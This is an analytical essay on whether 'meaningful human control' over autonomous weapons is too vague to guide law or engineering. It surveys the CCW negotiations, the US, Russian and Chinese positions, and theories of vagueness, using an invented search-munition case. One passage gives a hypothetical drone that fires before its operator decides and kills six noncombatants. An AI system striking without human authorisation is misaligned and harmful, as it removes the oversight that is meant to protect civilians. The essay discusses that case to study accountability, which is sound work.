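# Is "Meaningful Human Control" Too Vague to Guide Weapons Design or Law?

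## The phrase, the weapons and the people who must apply it

Meaningful human control is the demand that people keep more than nominal control over the use of force. The phrase comes from the international debate about autonomous weapon systems, in which many states and campaign groups want to write that demand into law. Critics, including the United States, Russia and some scholars, answer that "meaningful" is too vague. They say that government lawyers cannot find a threshold in the word and engineers cannot build to it. Whether they are right depends a good deal on who is using the phrase and for what purpose.

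### Weapons that find their own targets

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can identify, select and engage (apply force to) targets without further human intervention in those functions. After a person switches it on, its sensors register heat, shape, movement or radio emissions. The system compares these readings with a generalised description, called the target profile, and strikes when they match. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which works to strengthen the law of armed conflict, explains that the user therefore cannot determine in advance what the weapon will strike, or exactly when and where.

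Under the ICRC's definition, a weapon can be autonomous without using artificial intelligence. The definition covers landmines, as crude autonomous weapons, along with certain loitering munitions, which wait over an area before they attack, and the close-in guns that shoot down missiles approaching a ship. It excludes missiles that only steer themselves or lock on to a target that a person has already chosen. Apart from mines, armed forces have mostly used autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, in places without civilians and with an operator who can step in, though the ICRC sees those limits loosening.

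The search-munition case is a hypothetical example with invented numbers. A munition searches 100 square kilometres for 30 minutes for mobile air-defence radars and attacks when it finds one. A link lets an operator abort. Real weapons work on the same principle. The British organisation Article 36, which campaigns for legal controls on weapons, described one kind in *Structuring debate on autonomous weapons systems* (2013). A commander fires a sensor-fused shell over a target area but does not choose which object it hits. The shell strikes the first object that fits the profile of a combat vehicle, for example by its heat signature.

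The numbers in the invented case were chosen to make it hard to judge. A hundred square kilometres is a square ten kilometres on a side, and a lorry-mounted radar driving at 40 kilometres an hour could cross it and come back in half an hour. Whatever the commander knew at launch about who was standing near which radar may therefore be false by the time of the strike. On the other hand, an air-defence radar is clearly a military object, the search ends, and somebody can call it off. The case doesn't specify what the operator sees on the screen, how many munitions one operator watches, or whether the link survives jamming. Reasonable people could disagree about the case even if they knew those details.

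### What the law already requires

International humanitarian law governs conduct in armed conflict. Under the duty of distinction, attackers may direct force only at combatants and military objectives, not at civilians or civilian objects. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. The duty of precautions requires those who plan or decide upon an attack to verify the target, choose means and methods that spare civilians as far as feasible, and cancel or suspend the attack if it turns out to be unlawful.

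The commander has to assess the search munition's use before anyone knows which radar it will find. That includes judging whether ten minutes of searching would have been enough, whether the blast would reach the flats across the road, and whether the munition's profile of an air-defence radar could also fit the radar of a civilian airport. (Article 36 pointed out that a tractor or a school bus might match the heat signature that a sensor-fused shell is designed to detect.) In the ICRC's reading, the commander must assess every possible strike in advance, over the whole area and the whole period, allowing for foreseeable changes. The ICRC thinks this is possible only under strict limits on the weapon and its surroundings.

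Only people can owe these duties. A machine that strikes when it detects a heat pattern does not apply the law, as Article 36 (2016) stressed. It runs a process whose results a commander must have anticipated. The same background paper, by the organisation's managing partner Richard Moyes, emphasises the word "attack". The law requires a human judgment about each attack, but one attack may include several strikes on several objects, and no provision fixes how far apart in space or time those strikes may be. If the search munition's whole half-hour search counts as one attack, a single judgment at launch may be enough. If the attack begins only when the munition has found a particular radar, somebody has to judge at that moment. Moyes worried that autonomy would lead people to interpret "attack" so broadly that one judgment covered a whole campaign.

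### How the CCW decides

States discuss these weapons chiefly within the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 framework treaty with separate protocols for particular weapons such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. It has 128 member countries, according to *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026), an Associated Press report published by WFTV. They decide by consensus, so any one of them can stop an agreement. Human Rights Watch (2026) accused some states of using that rule to block progress. The rule probably also favors terms that each delegation can interpret in its own way.

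The parties set up the Group of Governmental Experts in 2016 after some years of informal meetings, and it has discussed the subject since 2017, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. Its mandate for the 2024 to 2026 sessions was to formulate elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", which left open whether the result would be binding. Its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, worked from successive drafts known as the rolling text. He told states, in a session transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, that the Group had spent 30 days of formal meetings on the text over three years and had adopted its report on 4 September 2026. In November the parties extended the Group's work through 2028 without committing to binding rules, Anews reported.

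Even characterizing the weapons took years. The Congressional Research Service (2025), which briefs the US Congress, found no universally accepted definition and quoted a provisional formula from November 2024 for systems that "identify and/or select, and engage" a target. The Group's *Rolling text* (2025) had dropped the "and/or" by December 2025. According to the United Nations transcript, the chair recorded an understanding on the last day of talks that the characterization depends on what a system can do, regardless of what its designers intended. He added that a system still fits the characterization if its users name only a class of targets and the system picks among them, but that the case is different if the users themselves have determined a specific group, such as a particular enemy formation.

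The United States classifies a weapon by how it is used. In *Agenda item 5(b)* (2020), its delegation described a missile that is semi-autonomous when an operator fires it at one identified tank, but autonomous when the operator fires it to loiter over an area and find a tank on its own. The search munition counts as an autonomous weapon system under either approach, because its operator has specified a type of radar rather than a particular radar.

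### Where the phrase came from

Article 36 introduced the phrase in *Killer Robots* (April 2013), a critique of British policy. A minister had just assured the House of Lords that the operation of weapon systems would always be under human control. But in a 2011 doctrine note, the Ministry of Defence had written that letting an unmanned aircraft fire based on its own sensors would be only a small technical step, and entirely legal if the controlling system assessed the legal principles properly. The two positions were compatible because "human control" by itself excluded so little. Article 36 observed that a human always sets the parameters of a mission, but did not think that sufficient.

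It therefore asked the government to commit to "meaningful human control over individual attacks" and to explain what that involved. It also began to define the phrase by listing three elements, which were adequate information for the operator and the planners, a positive human action to begin the attack, and accountability for the outcome.

The demand for meaningful human control rests on two premises, which Article 36 sketched in a memo of November 2013 and set out formally in 2016. The first is that force applied by a machine with no human control is broadly unacceptable. The second is that a person who simply presses a "fire" button when a computer prompts them, without understanding or awareness, is not in control in any substantive sense. It follows that there must be some human control and that it must be substantial, and "meaningful" is the label for that threshold.

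The first premise rules out little that states want, and Article 36 itself expected no state to argue for a weapon that roams at will and kills without reporting back. The second matters more because, without it, almost any weapon could be defended on the grounds that there was a person at the console. But the two premises address only the extremes. Most of the weapons that armed forces are likely to want, including the search munition, fall between the machine that roams at will and the operator who presses a button whenever a light comes on.

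Article 36 left that middle ground open on purpose. It used "meaningful" to rule out nominal control and to invite states to supply the rest, and in 2016 it offered them a longer list of elements to work from. When critics objected to the word, Article 36 replied that "appropriate", "effective", "sufficient" or "necessary" would be just as vague until somebody defined the control in question. This is a fair defence of "meaningful" against the alternatives, but with it Article 36 also concedes that the phrase was never a finished rule. Its usefulness to a lawyer or an engineer depends on definitions that others still had to write.

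Meanwhile, UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute, noticed that speakers were shortening "meaningful human control over individual attacks" to "meaningful human control". Without the last three words, a listener could think humans had to control the weapon, its critical functions or each attack, and those are different demands.

### The charge of vagueness

As early as 2014, participants at an ICRC expert meeting recognised the importance of human control over selecting and attacking targets but were less clear about what would make that control meaningful, according to the meeting's report. Critics have since raised this lack of clarity as a problem for both law and weapons design.

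The legal objection is that the phrase sets no threshold, while a legal requirement has to separate permitted conduct from forbidden conduct. If it is acceptable for the search munition to search 100 square kilometres, the phrase does not settle whether 400 is acceptable too. Nor does it settle whether six hours is acceptable if 30 minutes is. It does give some guidance, since Article 36 argued that, in surroundings of equal complexity, more area and more time mean less control. But that does not establish how much area or time is too much. Article 36 raised a similar puzzle about a group of fighting vehicles spread over a wider and wider area, of which the commander knows less and less. It granted that neither existing law nor its own list of elements immediately settles when the commander knows too little.

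The objection about design is that the phrase yields no verifiable requirement, meaning one that a system can pass or fail in a test. An example of a verifiable requirement is "The munition shall break off within two seconds of an abort command" (the figure is only an illustration). "The operator shall have meaningful control of the munition" is not verifiable, at least not yet, because two competent people could watch the same trial and reach opposite conclusions without either making a mistake.

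Resolving the vagueness for law may not resolve it for design, or the reverse. A court can decide afterwards whether a commander had enough control, and enough such decisions might eventually produce a workable legal threshold, but the engineer will have fixed the design years earlier. A munition could also pass the two-second test every time even though its operator did not know what they would be aborting.

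### Four people with different needs

Treaty drafters need words that states will accept and that still commit them to something. Under the consensus rule, getting states to accept a text tends to take priority over committing them to anything, and their agreement can hide disagreement about what the text means. Just before the Group adopted its report, according to the United Nations transcript of the session, Turkey's delegate put on record that references to control and human judgment set no new legal standard and do not require constant direct control in every phase of a weapon's use.

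The legal reviewer works for a state and conducts its weapon review, the legal examination of a new weapon before use. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the protection of war victims, requires every state that has joined the treaty to conduct these reviews. The reviewer needs a criterion to decide from design documents and trial results whether the weapon may enter service, perhaps with conditions. In 2013 the British organisation Article 36, which shares its name with the provision, argued against the British government that if a weapon needs human involvement to pass review, somebody has to define that involvement first. Britain did not publish its reviews, so outsiders could not tell whether anybody had done so.

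Engineers need the requirement early and broken down into specifics, such as how large the search area may be, when the munition must stop searching and disarm itself, what the operator sees, and how much delay on the link is tolerable. The draft elements of 2026 partly met this need. The ICRC, in its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), urged states to keep a provision that the identification, selection and engagement functions be "adequately predictable and reliable", and called such requirements essential to making human control meaningful. Engineers know how to work on predictability and reliability, but "adequately" leaves open the same question of degree as "meaningful" did.

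The tester has to find out whether the control works when the intended operators use the finished system. The draft that the ICRC endorsed called for testing in realistic and variable operational environments. For the search munition, a tester could park a radar next to a mock clinic, run the attack 50 times with different crews and count how often they abort in time. Somebody must set the pass mark beforehand so that the tester can judge whether a result such as 43 out of 50 is good enough.

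## What the United States, Russia and other states object to

The governments that resist "meaningful human control" disagree about what is wrong with it. The United States objects to the word "control" at least as much as to "meaningful". Russia accepts human control but wants each state to decide for itself what that involves. China has adopted the phrase in a proposal that would ban very little.

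In Human Rights Watch's *Statement on Meaningful Human Control, CCW meeting on lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2018), the researcher Bonnie Docherty told delegates that virtually all states wanted to maintain human control over the use of force and had various terms for the concept. The governments' own papers make it hard to believe that they all meant the same thing.

### The United States: judgment instead of control

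The fullest American account is *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018), a US working paper for the Group of Governmental Experts. It argues that a weapon should do what its commander and operator intend, and that the main danger is an "unintended engagement", in which force damages people or objects that the operators did not mean to target. An engagement can be unintended even without a malfunction, for example if the two sides agree a cease-fire after launch and the weapon then strikes a target the commander had authorised. Pentagon policy therefore requires a weapon to finish its engagement within the time its commander intended, and otherwise to break off or get further input from the operator.

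On this view, the half-hour limit on the search munition matters more than whether anyone steers it during that time, because the limit keeps the strike close to what the commander knew and wanted at launch.

In the working paper, the United States objects that "human control" is open to "divergent interpretations", but it does not call the phrase subjective, and most of its argument concerns the word "control". It argues that control systems differ so much from weapon to weapon that lessons about one rarely apply to another. It also argues that earlier weapons treaties aimed to protect civilians, never to increase human control for its own sake, and that control is useful only so far as it serves that aim.

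The United States also denied that autonomy reduces control. It cited the High-speed Anti-Radiation Missile, a close relative of the search munition, which senses a category of target and guides itself there. The people who fire it choose when, where and how to apply force, and in the American view the missile comes closer to their intended effect than an unguided weapon would. The United States also cited an Air Force system that takes over an aircraft about to hit the ground and hands it back once the danger has passed. The pilot loses control for a few seconds, but the system prevents a crash, as the pilot wants.

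The aircraft example is less helpful than it looks, because no pilot wants to fly into the ground by accident and engineers can build that wish into the software years ahead. What a commander wants the search munition to do depends on who is standing beside the radar, which the engineers cannot know. The machine can reliably carry out an intention only if somebody has formed one that covers the case.

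The working paper's most useful passage distinguishes judgment from control. The United States wrote that an operator might have "meaningful control over every aspect of a weapon system" and still exercise almost no judgment, because the operator presses the button by reflex whenever the system recommends a strike. Campaigners built their own case on the same operator, whom Roff and Moyes (2021), in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons*, treat as having control in name only. Both sides therefore condemn the same conduct. They disagree about whether judgment is part of control or needs its own name, but the answer makes little difference in this case.

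The difference between judgment and control matters more when a commander judges well but can't control the weapon after launch. Suppose the search munition has no abort link, and its commander studies the area for an hour, finds no civilians near any likely radar position and then launches. The commander has exercised judgment over the use of force, but nobody can intervene for the next 30 minutes. A government that asks for appropriate judgment could accept this, while one that asks for control over each strike could not.

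The American papers also tend to equate control with manual control. The 2018 paper defends weapons that people use "without manually controlling the weapons system at all times" and argues that commanders remain responsible even when they have no manual control. *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026) is a sympathetic account of US policy from the Lieber Institute, the US Military Academy's institute for the law of war. It explains the concern that a rigid requirement of meaningful human control could hold operators in constant manual mode and slow them down against fast threats. Some governments may want constant manual control, but the phrase "meaningful human control" does not require it. An operator can satisfy all three elements that Article 36 listed in 2013 without manually controlling the weapon after launch.

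### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The United States prefers the wording of Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, which was issued in 2012 and updated in 2023. In May 2026, Gerald Mako and Aasim Al-Thani, writing for the Lieber Institute, still described it as the foundation of the American approach. Its central requirement is that designers leave commanders and operators able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Other parts of the directive cover testing, training and commanders who might use a weapon outside the conditions of its approval.

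The United States defended the word "appropriate" in 2018 because it is flexible. The right amount of human judgment can differ between weapons, between land and sea, and between two functions of the same weapon. Sometimes less judgment is better, as with the Phalanx gun on a warship, which tracks and shoots down incoming missiles faster and more accurately than any gunner could. A rule that made a sailor approve each burst would get sailors killed. The United States expected such cases to become more common as autonomous functions improve. It also said that the directive was deliberately worded to permit weapons whose programming makes "decisions" about targeting.

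That defence is reasonable for the Phalanx, but "appropriate" has no lower limit. Mako and Al-Thani cite Lavender, an Israeli system that generated tens of thousands of potential human targets in Gaza after October 2023. In the accounts they summarise, operators often spent about twenty seconds on a target before approving the strike. Lavender only recommended targets, and the authors grant that the systems and the rules of engagement differ markedly from American doctrine. But a person approved each strike, and Mako and Al-Thani fear that a flexible standard shrinks to nominal oversight once the volume of targets is high enough. An official could defend twenty seconds as appropriate to the circumstances without misusing the word.

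The American delegation took the same view in the Group of Governmental Experts' debate over the rolling text. In 2025, according to *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, a newsletter from Reaching Critical Will, the disarmament programme of the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom, the delegation called "context-appropriate human judgement and control" a new term that international humanitarian law does not require. It said that states interpret both this term and "meaningful human control" differently, and that treating judgment and control "in a single package" left even more room for different interpretations. It wanted the Group to spell out what existing law requires and which measures help to implement it. In March 2026, according to Mako and Al-Thani, the delegation rejected the term "human control" altogether and proposed "good faith human judgement and care".

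Six months later, the United States had shifted its position somewhat. The Group's agreed elements of September 2026 refer to "control and human judgment", where "human" qualifies "judgment" but not obviously "control". The American delegate praised those paragraphs at a preparatory meeting the following week. According to the United Nations' automatic transcript, the delegate said the Group had explained why control and human judgment are necessary for complying with humanitarian law and how the two relate to each other. The United States can evidently tolerate the word "control" in some settings.

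### Russia: control in whatever form a state chooses

Russia has never rejected human control in principle. In *Potential opportunities and limitations of military uses of lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2019), it called such control an important limiting factor. It proposed that a weapon's control system should allow a human operator "or the upper-level control system" to intervene, up to and including switching the weapon off. Read literally, the second option need not involve a person. Russia also said that the specific forms and methods of human control should be left to states, a position it has repeated ever since.

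The same paper would have limited the Group's discussion to "unmanned technical means other than ordnance" that carry out missions "without any involvement of the operator". The search munition falls outside this definition both because it is ordnance and because its operator can abort. The definition is also hard to reconcile with Russia's demand that an operator be able to intervene. Unless "involvement" means active steering, any weapon that meets the demand falls outside the definition.

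The Russian Federation's *Considerations for the report of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2021) declared Russia committed to human control however advanced the weapons become. In the next paragraph, it dismissed "meaningful human control" as "generally not relevant to the law" and likely to politicise the discussion. Russia did not deny that people must decide. It wrote that the official who gives a weapon its task and orders its use bears responsibility and should have "adequate" knowledge and skills. It also suggested that limits on tasks, targets, duration and area could make the weapons more predictable and so help users comply with the law. Article 36 had also argued for attention to area and time. But Russia denied that other states could turn these considerations into a legal standard and hold it to them.

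By June 2026 the list had grown. The Russian Federation (2026), in a paper on military artificial intelligence, named as possible methods of human control:

- greater reliability and fault tolerance
- limits on target types, duration, area and scale
- timely intervention and deactivation
- testing in a real operational environment
- admitting only trained people to operate the system
- control over production, disassembly and disposal

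An engineer could work with most of these. The search munition, which hunts one type of target in a bounded area for a bounded time and has an abort link, fits the list fairly well. A version that searched for six hours over an area ten times as large would too, because Russia attached no values to any item and did not say how many items a state must adopt. The last item, quality control in the factory, is odd because it makes a weapon less likely to malfunction but gives nobody a say in what the weapon hits.

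In the same paper, Russia makes the charge of subjectivity that people often attribute to Washington. It objects that the standards of "responsible application" promoted at a series of international summits on military artificial intelligence are subjective and do not settle "who determines, and by what criteria" whether a state's use is responsible. It also calls reliability, explainability and traceability "subjective" and "non-legal", and considers it inappropriate to bring them into the deliberations. Two pages later, however, Russia lists reliability first among the ways to maintain human control. At the September meeting, Brazil's delegate regretted that the Group's final text no longer referred to reliability, predictability and traceability, as every earlier version had.

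Russia's delegate repeated at that meeting that human control over how the weapons function is an important element in complying with humanitarian law, and that states should choose the forms and methods of that control. Austria's delegate asked for legal clarity instead of "a myriad of national approaches and interpretations". Under Russia's approach, two states could agree that the search munition must be under human control even if one meant a crew watching a video feed and the other meant a factory inspection.

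The Lieber Institute's *No New Rules Needed* (2026), also by Mako, describes Russian drones in Ukraine that trail a fibre-optic cable. Jamming does not break the connection, so the operator watches and steers in real time and can call off the attack at any moment. Russian forces have nonetheless used these drones to deliberately target civilians, Mako writes. This supports the American point that control is a means and not an end, since a person in full control can intend a crime. But a commander who wants to obey the law still needs some way to stop an attack that has gone wrong.

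### China and Israel

China endorses the phrase "meaningful human control". Its delegates have repeatedly said that autonomous weapon systems must stay under such control to meet the standards of humanitarian law, according to Mako's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* (Lieber Institute, 2026). China also says it supports a binding treaty, but only "when conditions are ripe", meaning after states have agreed on definitions and scope.

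The definitions remove most of the endorsement's force. In a 2022 working paper, China proposed to prohibit only weapons that are lethal, fully autonomous (so that nobody can intervene), impossible to terminate once started, and indiscriminate in their effects, and that also evolve in ways nobody controls. A weapon that lacks any one of these five traits would be permissible with "appropriate" human involvement, the same adjective the United States uses.

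The search munition's abort link is enough to exclude it from the prohibited class. It would still be excluded without the link, because it attacks a specific type of military radar and does not rewrite its own behaviour. It is hard to think of a weapon with all five traits that an armed force would want to buy. Humanitarian law already forbids weapons that are indiscriminate by nature, so the fourth trait limits China's prohibition to weapons that are unlawful anyway. Mako concludes that the threshold allows a wide range of systems, many of which China is developing.

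A state can therefore support meaningful human control and give up almost nothing. This favours the critics, since a phrase means little by itself if China and the campaigners can both endorse it while disagreeing about nearly every actual weapon. But China's proposal is narrow because it covers only weapons with all five of its fairly specific traits, which shows that precise wording can make a requirement as ineffective as vague wording can.

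Israel objected to the tone of campaigners' arguments. In 2022 its delegation urged states to "avoid apocalyptic imagery" and to hold only "informed" discussions, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 10, No. 2*, which adds that Israel is developing autonomous weapons itself. These remarks don't show whether Israel would accept "meaningful", "appropriate" or any other adjective for human control in a legal text.

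### Is the complaint about vagueness or about being bound?

Article 36 pointed out early on that "appropriate" does not help the legal reviewer any more than "meaningful" does. The two terms are about equally precise, but they differ slightly. "Appropriate" at least implies that the level of judgment should fit the weapon and its setting. "Meaningful" rules out control that exists in name only, whereas the United States holds that less human involvement can be more appropriate.

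Vagueness alone therefore cannot explain the American objection. The United States values flexibility in its own term but treats it as a defect in "meaningful human control". Mako and Al-Thani report that it also consistently opposes any fixed threshold, on the ground that a fixed line would be arbitrary and would ignore context. These objections are compatible, because a state can reasonably believe that every available version of a new rule would be worse than no new rule. A sharper definition of "meaningful" would thus probably not win American support.

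Both governments also accept open wording in existing law. The 2018 working paper recommends that states follow the general principles of the law of war, including humanity and honour. It also praises the Martens Clause, an 1899 provision that relies on "the laws of humanity" and "the dictates of the public conscience" where no specific rule applies. The United States (2019) called existing humanitarian law a comprehensive framework for autonomy in weapons. Russia's June 2026 paper observed that the treaty article requiring weapon reviews does not explain how to conduct them, and welcomed the omission because it permits a "flexible and effective approach". Given this acceptance of gaps in existing law, it is difficult to see why a gap should be fatal to a new duty.

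The voting record supports the same conclusion. In November 2025, 156 states in a UN General Assembly committee supported a resolution urging progress towards a binding instrument. The United States and Russia voted against it and China abstained, according to Mako. Mako and Al-Thani also mention a dispute in which the American company Anthropic wanted extra contractual limits on the use of its artificial intelligence models in fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon refused and insisted on "any lawful use". This is weak evidence, because a government may have other reasons to refuse a supplier's terms, but it fits a general reluctance to accept new limits, however they are worded.

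It is harder to tell why the United States and Russia both joined the September 2026 consensus on a text that requires control and human judgment. They may have done so because its elements do not bind anyone yet, because the text had become more specific, or both. The Group's chair said that it specifies how people exercise control and judgment, and the American delegate praised it for explaining how the two concepts relate. The delegate then asked for more detail on how existing law applies to these weapons, which suggests that the United States does not simply prefer vague language. Reluctance to be bound seems to explain more of the record than a dislike of unclear wording, but not all of it.

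### The objectors' best answer

A flexible term can work as one organisation's internal policy and still fail as a legal prohibition. This argument is a stronger defence than the ones these governments usually give. The 2018 paper comes close to it when it opposes turning best practices into international standards, but the reason it gives is that technology would soon make such standards obsolete. That objection applies much more to detailed rules than to open-ended ones.

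Suppose a Pentagon programme office wants to know whether the search munition leaves its operator an appropriate level of judgment. The directive does not answer that question, but it requires senior officials to do so. They review any weapon that uses autonomy in a new way, once before formal development and again before it enters service, with help from military, legal, acquisition and policy staff. The Pentagon can correct a bad decision or amend the directive. This process gives engineers a decision they can build to, even though the word "appropriate" remains vague.

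If a prohibition binding 128 states used the same word, or "meaningful", no one would have the reviewing officials' job. One government could conclude that the munition may search 400 square kilometres and another that 50 is too much, and each could accuse the other in good faith of breaking the treaty. If a breach were also a crime, a commander might learn only at trial what the treaty prohibited. Governments that take the law seriously would restrict themselves by reading the term strictly, while the rest would read it loosely. Russia's question about who determines, and by what criteria, is a strong objection to such a prohibition.

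International humanitarian law already relies on an imprecise standard when it forbids attacks that cause "excessive" civilian harm, and states keep that standard even though no authority rules on most attacks. Armed forces do have long experience of applying "excessive" and almost none of applying "meaningful", as the objectors can point out. But armed forces gain such experience mostly by working under a standard, and nobody has yet had to work under "meaningful human control".

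Internal policy also gives no rights to anyone outside the organisation. The United States can rewrite Directive 3000.09 without asking another government, and other governments cannot appeal when US officials decide that a level of human judgment is appropriate. Russia's position has the same weakness. If each state chooses its own forms and methods of control, the state that launches the search munition also decides whether it had the munition under control.

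## Identifying which kind of unclarity is at issue

People who call "meaningful human control" too vague often have different faults in mind. At a 2015 CCW meeting, several states called the concept "too vague, subjective and unclear", according to the chair's report, quoted in *A Meaningful Floor for "Meaningful Human Control"* (Crootof 2016). *Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt 2023) describes the parameters of "meaningful" as subjective, complex, pluralistic and ambiguous in one sentence. These faults need different remedies. For example, if a term has two meanings, adding a number to it doesn't settle what the number measures.

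### Four faults and how to test for them

A term is vague when it has borderline cases that no further facts would settle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* reports wide agreement that borderline cases are the mark of vagueness, and contrasts vagueness with ambiguity. "Tall" is vague because you can measure a man to the nearest millimetre and still be unsure whether he is tall.

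A term is ambiguous when it has distinct meanings, as "bank" does. A requirement is underspecified when it leaves out details that somebody could supply. "Carry a fire extinguisher" doesn't specify a size or type, but a regulator can add both without changing what a fire extinguisher is.

In *Essentially Contested Concepts* (1956), the philosopher W. B. Gallie described the remaining kind of unclarity. An essentially contested concept is a value-laden concept, such as democracy or art, that people share and understand well enough to discuss, while permanently disagreeing about what deserves the name.

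Lawyers tend to group such problems together. American courts can strike down a statute as "void for vagueness", and Waldron (1994), in *Vagueness in law and language*, separated the problems of meaning that lawyers associate with that doctrine, distinguishing vagueness from ambiguity and from contestability. Contestability is close to Gallie's idea.

| Fault | Test | What would help |
|---|---|---|
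| Vagueness | Give competent users every fact about a case and see whether they still can't say if the term applies | A cut-off, or somebody with authority to decide doubtful cases |
| Ambiguity | Look for a case in which the same sentence is true in one sense and false in another | Stating the intended sense |
| Underspecification | See whether a drafter could add the missing detail without changing the sense of the term | Supplying the detail |
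| Essential contestedness | See whether users who agree on the facts and understand each other's readings still dispute which reading is best | A working definition for a particular purpose, which won't end the wider dispute |

A phrase can have several of these faults at once. "Meaningful" is mainly vague and contested, "control" is mainly ambiguous, and the whole phrase is underspecified.

### Lengthening the search one minute at a time

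The search-munition case shows the vagueness of "meaningful" if we vary only the search time. In this version there is no abort link, so control depends on what the commander knew at launch, and we assume for now that such knowledge can amount to control.

Suppose the munition searches for one minute, just after the commander has viewed the whole area through a drone's camera. A lorry-mounted radar driving at 40 kilometres an hour covers about 670 metres in that time, so the commander still knows roughly where everything is. Most people who accept control in advance would probably call this control meaningful. If the munition searches for three days and nobody looks at the area again, hardly anyone would call the control meaningful, because what the commander saw is useless by then.

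The first case can be turned into the second by adding a minute at a time. After five minutes the lorry could be 3.3 kilometres from where the commander last saw it. After ten it could be 6.7 kilometres away, and a circle with that radius is larger than the whole search area. The commander clearly has less control than before, but no single minute turns meaningful control into something less. If seven minutes is acceptable, it is hard to see why eight is not, and about 4,300 such steps lead to three days. Schiffer (2015), in *Philosophical and Jurisprudential Issues of Vagueness*, describes the ancient version of this puzzle, in which one grain of sand never makes the difference between a heap and something smaller, so nobody can say where heaps begin.

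Further facts wouldn't settle whether eleven minutes is too long. A reviewer might learn the speed of every vehicle and the position of every civilian at launch and still not know. Some of the doubt about the original case comes instead from details it leaves out, which the reviewer can ask about. Only the doubt that remains after those questions are answered comes from vagueness.

This alone does not make the phrase useless, because the same argument applies to "excessive" and "feasible" in existing law and to most ordinary adjectives. Endicott (1997) argued in *The Use of Vague Language in Law and Adjudication* that nobody can eliminate vagueness from law, and that it leaves some but not all legal requirements indeterminate. A three-day search clearly fails the requirement even if an eleven-minute search is a doubtful case, and longer searches still count as less controlled than shorter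 ones.

Part of Endicott's argument also supports the critics. He suggested, more tentatively, that the indeterminate cases are not trivial or marginal, and in *Vagueness in Law* (2000) he accepted the uncomfortable consequence that judges cannot always decide a case by applying the law. A careful engineer can stay out of the doubtful range by limiting the search to five minutes, but the munition will then find fewer radars, and an enemy whose engineers read the word generously will have the more capable weapon.

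This matters more if the range of doubtful cases is wide, and Crootof thinks it is. She puts a well-trained, informed person who monitors and approves everything the weapon does at one end, and an untrained person who presses the button and will probably take the blame at the other. Cyber defence is her example from the middle, because attacks arrive too fast for anyone to approve each response. It isn't obvious whether the standard for cyber defence should be the same as for a missile.

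Crootof nevertheless defends the phrase. She argues that its imprecision may be a strength, because states often agree on a loose principle first and work out its content later. She compares it with the existing ban on weapons that are indiscriminate by nature, which is also clear in extreme cases and leaves room for honest disagreement in between. When campaigners argued that this ban already covered anti-personnel landmines, the United States replied that "smart" mines, which destroy or deactivate themselves, were not unlawful in themselves. The comparison only partly supports her argument, because the general ban never settled the dispute about mines. A separate 1997 treaty did so by prohibiting anti-personnel mines outright, but only for the states that joined.

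### Control of what?

Suppose engineers have programmed the search munition carefully and staff officers have spent a week choosing where to use it. The officer who launches it knows only the coordinates and has no abort link. The munition is probably under meaningful human control if the phrase refers to the weapon's design or to the whole process of choosing and attacking targets, but probably not if it refers to this single attack by this officer. Neither judgment has to be borderline, because they answer different questions.

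Governments have used "meaningful human control" in widely different senses. Crootof imagines three states that all endorse the phrase. One requires an informed human to approve each action, another requires only that an operator can watch and veto, and a third considers the original programming sufficient. The third position has some basis in fact. Crootof cites a report from the 2014 talks that an American delegate implied humans would of course control autonomous weapons because they had programmed them.

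This confusion can misdirect an inquiry, as a hypothetical case in the Modern War Institute's *What is meaningful human control anyway* shows. A drone predicts that a vehicle will enter a residential area in fifteen seconds and requests its operators' permission to strike. With three seconds left and the operator still deliberating, the drone fires and kills six noncombatants. In the Institute's view, asking only whether the operator had meaningful human control is a mistake. The operator clearly had none over that strike, but an inquiry that stopped there would miss whoever built or approved a drone that would fire without an answer.

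Scholars who study military practice tend to look at the whole targeting process. Ekelhof's *Lifting the Fog of Targeting* (2018) argued that any analysis of human control should begin with how armed forces select and attack targets. Her *Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons* (2019) complained that nobody knows what meaningful human control means in practice, and that abstract concepts are of little use if they ignore the setting in which soldiers apply them. That complaint alone suggests underspecification, but her main evidence points to ambiguity. Before anyone activates a weapon, people set the objectives, specify how to select targets, estimate the damage to civilians and impose limits. She concluded that human control need not be directly linked to the weapon.

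Linda Eggert (2024), in a chapter of *Responsible Use of AI in Military Systems*, answers that this doesn't follow. People may well be in control before activation, but that doesn't show that nobody needs to be in control afterwards, which is the point in dispute. Her reply seems right. Ekelhof has shown that "control" can reasonably refer to the whole targeting process, but a campaigner who wants control over each strike is using the word in another sense and can accept everything she reports. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) make a similar objection to the Dutch government's approach, which locates control in a wider loop that includes planning. They find this approach deeply problematic insofar as it permits a weapon to act without human restraint after launch, especially among civilians.

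The choice between these senses decides whether the phrase permits autonomous weapons at all. Wood (2026) points out that some versions of meaningful human control amount to bans, because they rule out using a weapon in its fully autonomous mode. He argues that people can exercise control beforehand, by limiting where, when and against what the weapon operates. Calling the phrase only "vague" understates this disagreement, because a borderline case may concern a few minutes of searching, whereas Wood and the campaigners he criticises disagree about a whole class of weapons.

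"Control" is also ambiguous because it can mean either having the power to intervene or using it. *What does "Meaningful Human Control" mean?* quotes the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who defines control as a power that A has over B if A can drive B into whichever of its normal states A wants. By this definition, the operator of the search munition controls whether the search continues, but not which radar the munition attacks.

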